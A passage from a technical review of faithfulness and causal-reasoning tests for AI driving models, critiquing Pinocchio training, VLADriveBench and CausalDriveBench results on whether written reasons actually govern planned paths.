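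Training with the off-the-shelf judge produced reasons that fitted the images better, while training with Pinocchio produced paths that fitted the reasons better. The fit between reasons and images matters more if the main worry is that a model writes about pedestrians who aren't there.

Another comparison model was trained with something closer to an intervention. The researchers replaced its reason with one for a different manoeuvre, and the model earned more reward if this made its path less likely. It scored only 43.9% for consistency, almost the same as training for path accuracy alone, but consistency doesn't measure how much the path depends on the reason, which the reward was meant to increase. Editing the reason and measuring the change in the path, as the KAIST team did, would test this. The same test would show whether Pinocchio's training had strengthened that dependence or had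 only taught the model to write reasons that match its path better.

The claim of 1.6 times the responsiveness comes from 66 German scenes into which Gemini had painted a hazard, such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane or a fallen cyclist. Gemini also judged whether each model's reason and path responded to the hazard and matched each other. The Pinocchio-trained model passed the combined test in five scenes (7.6%) and Alpamayo 1.5 in three (4.6%), far too few to support a ratio. Alpamayo's percentages suggest that it was scored on only 65 scenes.

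Judged on the path alone, the Pinocchio-trained model responded in 21 scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 in 10, and the model trained only for path accuracy in 16. The gap between the Pinocchio-trained model and Alpamayo is large, but they differ in much more than their training reward. Gemini also added the hazard to a forward-camera frame, whereas Alpamayo normally receives 16 images. If the other images still showed a clear road, Alpamayo had conflicting evidence.

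The Pinocchio-trained model's path responded to the hazard in 21 scenes, but its written reason clearly identified the hazard in only 12. In at least nine of the 21 scenes, therefore, the reason did not clearly identify what the path was responding to. Even a model trained for consistency could apparently respond to a hazard without giving it as the reason. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can produce a perfectly consistent text and still compute its path some other way.

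### What a weak link leaves open

A weak link between the text and the path makes the text a poor explanation, but it doesn't show that the car is using the wrong cue. The planner may be responding directly to the pedestrian in the camera images. In an editing test, a car that ignored the false "road is clear" text and stopped for the pedestrian would look less faithful than one that followed the text, but it would be safer.

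*VLADriveBench* describes a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. The more the car's path depends on the model's text, the more the text explains, but the more harm an error in it can do, up to causing a crash. One possible compromise is to let the text influence ordinary decisions but limit how far it can override braking for an obstacle.

A model can fail one test of faithfulness and pass another. Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason suggested that the reason hardly mattered, while negating it suggested that it did. Manalu and colleagues cite recent work on language models that warns against judging faithfulness by a single measure. Their own test also pooled all kinds of driving decisions, so a model might depend on its text for lane changes but not for emergency stops, or the reverse.

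Text that doesn't cause the braking may still be useful as a warning. Among Yu and colleagues' 100 reliable reasons, the path was unsafe in 7 of the 26 cases where it didn't match the reason and in 2 of the 74 where it did. *Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs in eight ways and found that the disturbances that changed its reasons most often also changed its paths the most, with a correlation of 0.99. A badly degraded image could easily have caused both, so the correlation is weak evidence about why the car acted as it did, but a changed reason could still warn that something is wrong.

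Researchers could test whether a model brakes because of the pedestrian or because of the sentence about her by varying the two independently. The table shows how hard two invented models brake, in metres per second squared.

| Images | Text fed to the model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on the crossing | Pedestrian ahead | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Pedestrian on the crossing | Road clear | 3.5 | 0.5 |
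| Pedestrian removed | Pedestrian ahead | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Pedestrian removed | Road clear | 0 | 0 |

When the text is correct, nobody could tell the two models apart by their driving or their stated reasons. Model A responds mainly to the pedestrian in the images and would probably stop for her whatever text it generated. Model B responds mainly to the text, so its stated reason explains its braking better than Model A's does, but it will barely slow down for a pedestrian the text omits.

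## CausalDriveBench: a test of telling causes from bystander objects

The tests described so far change a model's images or its written reason and measure how far the planned path moves. *CausalDriveBench*, which researchers at Fastcode AI, Renesas and the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi published in September 2026, relies mainly on questions. A model receives a short recording from a car and must name the things in view that are affecting that car and say what would happen if they changed.

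### Active, dormant and distractor objects

CausalDriveBench sorts visible objects into three categories. S is the car's speed, acceleration and change of heading at time t₀. G is the scene as recorded, and G₋ₓ is the same scene with object X absent for the previous two seconds.

- X is active if S(G) ≠ S(G₋ₓ), meaning that the car would now be moving differently without it.
- X is dormant if it isn't active now but some state in R(X) would make it active. R(X) is the set of states that X could reach within half a second by one action of its own.
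- X is a distractor if it is neither active nor dormant.

Suppose a car is driving through a junction on a green light while a pedestrian waits at the crosswalk and another car is parked on the right.

| Object | If it had been absent | If it acts within half a second | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | The car would not be driving on as it is | – | Active |
| Waiting pedestrian | Nothing changes | She steps out and the car has to brake | Dormant |
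| Parked car | Nothing changes | It stays parked | Distractor |

Extra rules keep the dormant category small. A pedestrian who stands near the crosswalk facing away from the road doesn't count as dormant, and neither does a parked car whose door might open. But a parked truck counts as active if the driver is keeping to one side of the lane to clear it, even if the steering wheel is straight.

Within the half-second horizon, the pedestrian in the first invented example, who is 3 metres from the lane, would cover only 75 centimetres. If the driver had not yet reacted to her, she would be a distractor on a strict reading of the definition, although a good planner would already be braking.

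When two things would each stop the car on their own, neither would count as active under the formula. Removing one object from an image fails in the same case. CausalDriveBench avoids this problem with a separate rule that keeps both as causes when each constrains the car independently.

Nobody can rerun a recorded drive with a green light removed, so the labels are judgements based on how the car moved, and they depend on what its human driver did. Children outside a school count as active if the driver slowed down for them, but as dormant at most if the driver didn't, even if a competent driver would have slowed.

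The benchmark also leaves out two of the hazards described earlier. Its distractors are all road users, so it doesn't test whether a model would ignore a person on a billboard. It includes only visible objects, so a child hidden behind a queue of cars would be left out.

### Pearl's hierarchy in one junction

Judea Pearl's hierarchy has three levels, and a question about the green light illustrates each one.

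| Level | Question | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What tends to be present when the car drives on? | P(drive on \| green) |
| Intervention | What would the car do if the light turned red? | P(drive on \| do(red)) |
| Counterfactual | The car drove on at green. Would it have done so if the light had been red? | P(drive on if red \| green, drove on) |

The researchers add a level below these, discovery, which asks which visible things are affecting the car in the first place.

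The second and third questions sound alike, but a counterfactual has to use what actually happened. In one example, a car is going straight at moderate speed past a truck parked on the other side of the road, and the question is whether the car could have kept going without steering if the truck had drifted half a lane toward the centre line. The answer depends on the car's speed and the room it had. If the truck had pulled all the way across the lane, any driver would have had to react, so the researchers reject that version as too general. Dormant objects get no counterfactual questions, because they have not yet caused anything that could have turned out differently.

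The researchers work out the correct answer by tracing the effects of each change through the scene. For example, when a car is stopped behind another at a red light, removing the front car leaves the light red, so the rear car stays stopped. Turning the light green lets the front car go, so both move off. An answer key that ignored these links would have the wrong answer to many such questions.

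### From recorded drives to 7,285 questions

The recordings come from nuScenes, which Panda and colleagues also used when they removed objects from images. The researchers took four moments from each of 850 scenes, which gave 3,400 samples, and dropped 211 that had no road users nearby or no visible explanation for the car's behaviour. For each remaining sample, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 drafted a scene graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, using camera images, an overhead map, and the positions and speeds of other road users.

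People then checked every graph and corrected 46% of them. Claude had mostly named too many causes. The reviewers moved objects from the graph to the distractor list 1,739 times and from the list to the graph 314 times. Because nuScenes doesn't label the state of traffic lights, as *More Than Meets the Eye?* points out, Claude and the reviewers had to read the colours from the images.

The researchers kept a varied set of 815 samples and used language models to write questions from the samples' graphs. Of the 7,285 questions, 46.8% are about distractors, 33.2% about active objects and 20.0% about dormant ones. About 83% are yes-or-no questions, and the rest offer four options. Someone guessing at random would get half of the yes-or-no questions and a quarter of the others right, or 45.8% overall.

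For the audit, an annotator answered 365 of the questions without seeing the official answers and disagreed with three of those answers, an error rate of 0.82%. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.4%.

The categories are less certain than the answers. Two people independently labelled 50 samples, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.91 for distractors and 0.87 for active objects but only 0.63 for dormant ones. This is compatible with the audit because questions about dormant objects often state the change, so two people can agree that the car would have to brake if a pedestrian stepped out even if they disagree about whether she looked ready to.

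### How the 13 models scored

The researchers tested ten driving models and three general-purpose models that process both images and text. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, scored highest at 70.6%. Four driving models scored below chance: WiseAD (39.4%), Alpamayo 1.5 (36.9%), SimLingo (34.0%) and OmniDrive (24.1%).

The driving models scored on average 6.8 percentage points higher on questions about active objects than on questions about distractors. The general models scored 6.5 points higher on the distractor questions. The researchers conclude that driving models too readily treat a conspicuous object as a cause, which could make a car brake for something that doesn't matter.

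Each of these averages depends heavily on one model. ORION scored 47.8 points lower on active objects than on distractors, and without it the driving models' average lead for active objects would be 12.9 points. Among the three general models, Qwen3-VL accounts for most of the difference. Comparing each driving model with a general model from the same family as its language component gives better evidence. The last two columns show the score on active objects minus the score on distractors.

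| General model | Driving model | General model's score | Driving model's score | General model's gap | Driving model's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | OpenREAD | 66.0% | 63.8% | −16.7 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | UniDrive-VLA | 66.0% | 54.9% | −16.7 | +18.3 |
| InternVL-3.5 | RecogDrive | 62.9% | 54.3% | +0.5 | +24.0 |
| Cosmos-Reason-2 | Alpamayo 1.5 | 70.6% | 36.9% | −3.3 | +13.6 |

In all four pairs, the driving model has the lower score and leans further toward active objects. The shift is therefore probably real, but it may have a simpler cause than misunderstanding the scene. The right answer is no whenever a question asks whether removing a distractor would change what the car does, so a model that tends to answer yes would do badly on these questions without misjudging any particular object.

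The researchers suspect that some weak models have the opposite habit, answering no. They think this explains why SimLingo, WiseAD and Alpamayo 1.5 did unusually well on questions about two independent causes of the same behaviour, where they say no is often correct. That doesn't fit the other results. SimLingo scored 72% on those questions but only 24% on the ones about removing a distractor, where always answering no would have scored very well. Counting how often each model answered yes, and how often yes was correct, would show how much of the gap comes from such habits.

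### Lost understanding or lost answering skill

The scoring software searched each response for a yes, a no or a letter from A to D, and counted anything it couldn't read as wrong. ORION scored exactly 0% on the 1,213 multiple-choice questions, which the researchers attributed to the software failing to read its answers. On the yes-or-no questions, it scored 68.7%, the fourth-best result.

OmniDrive may have had the same problem. On four-option questions about which object was affecting the car, it scored 6.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. *OmniDrive* describes training data built around counterfactual reasoning, so unreadable answers seem a likelier explanation for the model's last place among the 13 than a lack of practice with causal questions.

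Alpamayo 1.5 lost the most in the paired comparison, 33.7 points. Formatting alone is unlikely to explain the loss, since the model got 47% of the same four-option questions right and the software could evidently read many of its answers. The researchers attribute the loss to reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for reasoning that matched its path. OpenREAD, which was rewarded for answering driving questions correctly whatever path it planned, lost only 2.3 points.

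Unsurprisingly, a model rewarded for answering questions stayed good at answering them. The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis. They based it on three models that differ in many other ways, and did not retrain any of them with a different reward.

They also looked for the source of the loss inside Alpamayo 1.5 by estimating, for each layer, the number of independent directions in which its internal numbers varied from one question to the next. On the three lower levels of question, this number averaged between 43 and 58 in the last ten layers of Cosmos-Reason-2, but between 1.4 and 3.7 in Alpamayo's, so Alpamayo's last ten layers responded to very different questions in nearly the same way. These layers also hardly changed the model's prediction of the next word.

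This suggests that Alpamayo's language output became much narrower during training, which could hurt its answers to any question, causal or not. A control would be to ask both models simple non-causal questions about the same images, such as what colour the light is. If Alpamayo's score fell as much on those, the drop on causal questions would be weak evidence about its understanding of causes.

### A correct answer about another driver

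A high score would not show what determines the model's own driving path. One question is, "What is primarily allowing you to make this left turn right now?" The options are the green signal, a gap left by a tanker truck, a car behind that is yielding, and an empty crosswalk. Anyone who knows how traffic lights work could guess the green signal without seeing the images. Running the benchmark with blank images would show how much of each score comes from general knowledge.

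The "you" in the question is also misleading, because a human driver made that turn. A model that chooses the green signal correctly explains the driver's decision, but if it were driving, it might turn because the car ahead was turning. Finding out which cue it would act on would require editing the image.

The researchers compared the question scores with the accuracy of the models' paths. Each model predicted the car's path for the next three seconds, and its error was the average distance between that path and the one the human driver took. UniDrive-VLA had the smallest error, 0.68 metres, but ranked seventh on the questions. InternVL-3.5 ranked fifth on the questions but had the second-largest error, 7.71 metres. Across all 13 models, the correlation between question score and path error was −0.1, where −1 would mean that better answers always went with smaller errors.

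The researchers call the two abilities statistically independent, but 13 models are too few to establish that. The result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Path error is also a poor measure of whether a model responds to the right cue, because a network without cameras can do well on nuScenes recordings, as described earlier.

### Paths for scenes that never happened

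The benchmark also tests whether a model changes its path when a question changes the scene. For example, a question might add a pedestrian who has stepped onto the crosswalk, and the model must give the path the car should now take. The researchers score that path against a reference path.

Claude Opus 4.6 built each synthetic reference path by choosing the car's position at half-second steps, while software checked lane position and looked for collisions and sudden changes in speed or direction. A final audit removed 177 of the 1,177 paths because they hit something or left the road. That left 1,000 paths, 209 for intervention questions and 791 for counterfactual ones.

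The audit shows that the reference paths are physically possible, but other paths might be as good or better. The software let speed change by at most 1.5 metres a second between steps, which limits braking to 3 metres per second squared, less than half of what a car can manage in an emergency. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres a second when a pedestrian steps out. If a model plans to brake at 7 metres per second squared and the reference path brakes at 3, the model's average error over three seconds is about 5.3 metres. That is worse than the 13 models' average of 4.46 metres on intervention questions, even though stopping sooner might be right.

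Many models barely changed their paths. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases, and RecogDrive's in 89.0%. WiseAD did best, changing its path suitably in 48.7% of cases, even though it had scored below chance on the questions. This is some evidence that answering questions and adjusting a path are separate skills in these models.

However, the pedestrian who stepped out existed only in the text, and the camera images still showed an empty crosswalk. A model that kept its path may have failed to follow the question, or it may have given more weight to the images than to the text. Adding the pedestrian to the images would test more fairly whether the model would brake for her.

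The published prompt for Alpamayo 1.5 has the model write its path as a list of coordinates, although Alpamayo normally plans with its action expert. If the researchers scored the written coordinates, they tested a different part of the model from the one meant to drive the car.

### Five false reasons in one scene

In a separate test, the researchers replaced models' written reasons with false ones, much as in the previous section's faithfulness tests. They used a single scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light. The five replacement reasons were that a pedestrian was approaching the crosswalk, that the light had turned red and the car must brake at once, that the car should accelerate through, that it should turn left, and that it should turn right. All but the instruction to accelerate, which the car was already doing, should have produced a clearly different path.

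With the camera images available, none of the five visibly affected the paths of Alpamayo 1.5 or OpenREAD. When the researchers masked the images, OpenREAD's paths spread out according to the reason given, and they spread further when the researchers also masked the car's past motion. Alpamayo's paths stayed bunched together even with both masked.

The main text calls this an existence proof, which is fair for a result from one scene. But one scene and two driving models can't support the appendix's broader conclusion that current driving models in general produce their reasoning alongside the path, without using it to plan.

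For Alpamayo 1.5, the result also conflicts with other tests. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, changing the meaning of the model's stated reason moved its path on real recordings, though usually not far. In *VLADriveBench*, a false sentence about a pedestrian shortened the distance the model planned to cover in the next two seconds by 0.35 metres on average. *CausalDriveBench* compared the paths in plots and rated the effects in words such as "no effect", so it could have missed a shift that small in a single plan. Such shifts add up over many plans, which is how the same sentence could slow the car so much in *VLADriveBench*'s closed-loop tests.

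A small effect is a less plausible explanation once the images and motion history are masked, because the false reason is then almost the only information left. It should have had more influence, as it did with OpenREAD. Either Alpamayo's action expert doesn't use the text even when it has little other input, or the replacement text never reached it. Researchers could check this by using the probe's procedure to feed in the sentences that made Alpamayo brake in *VLADriveBench*. If the path still didn't change, the procedure would probably be at fault.
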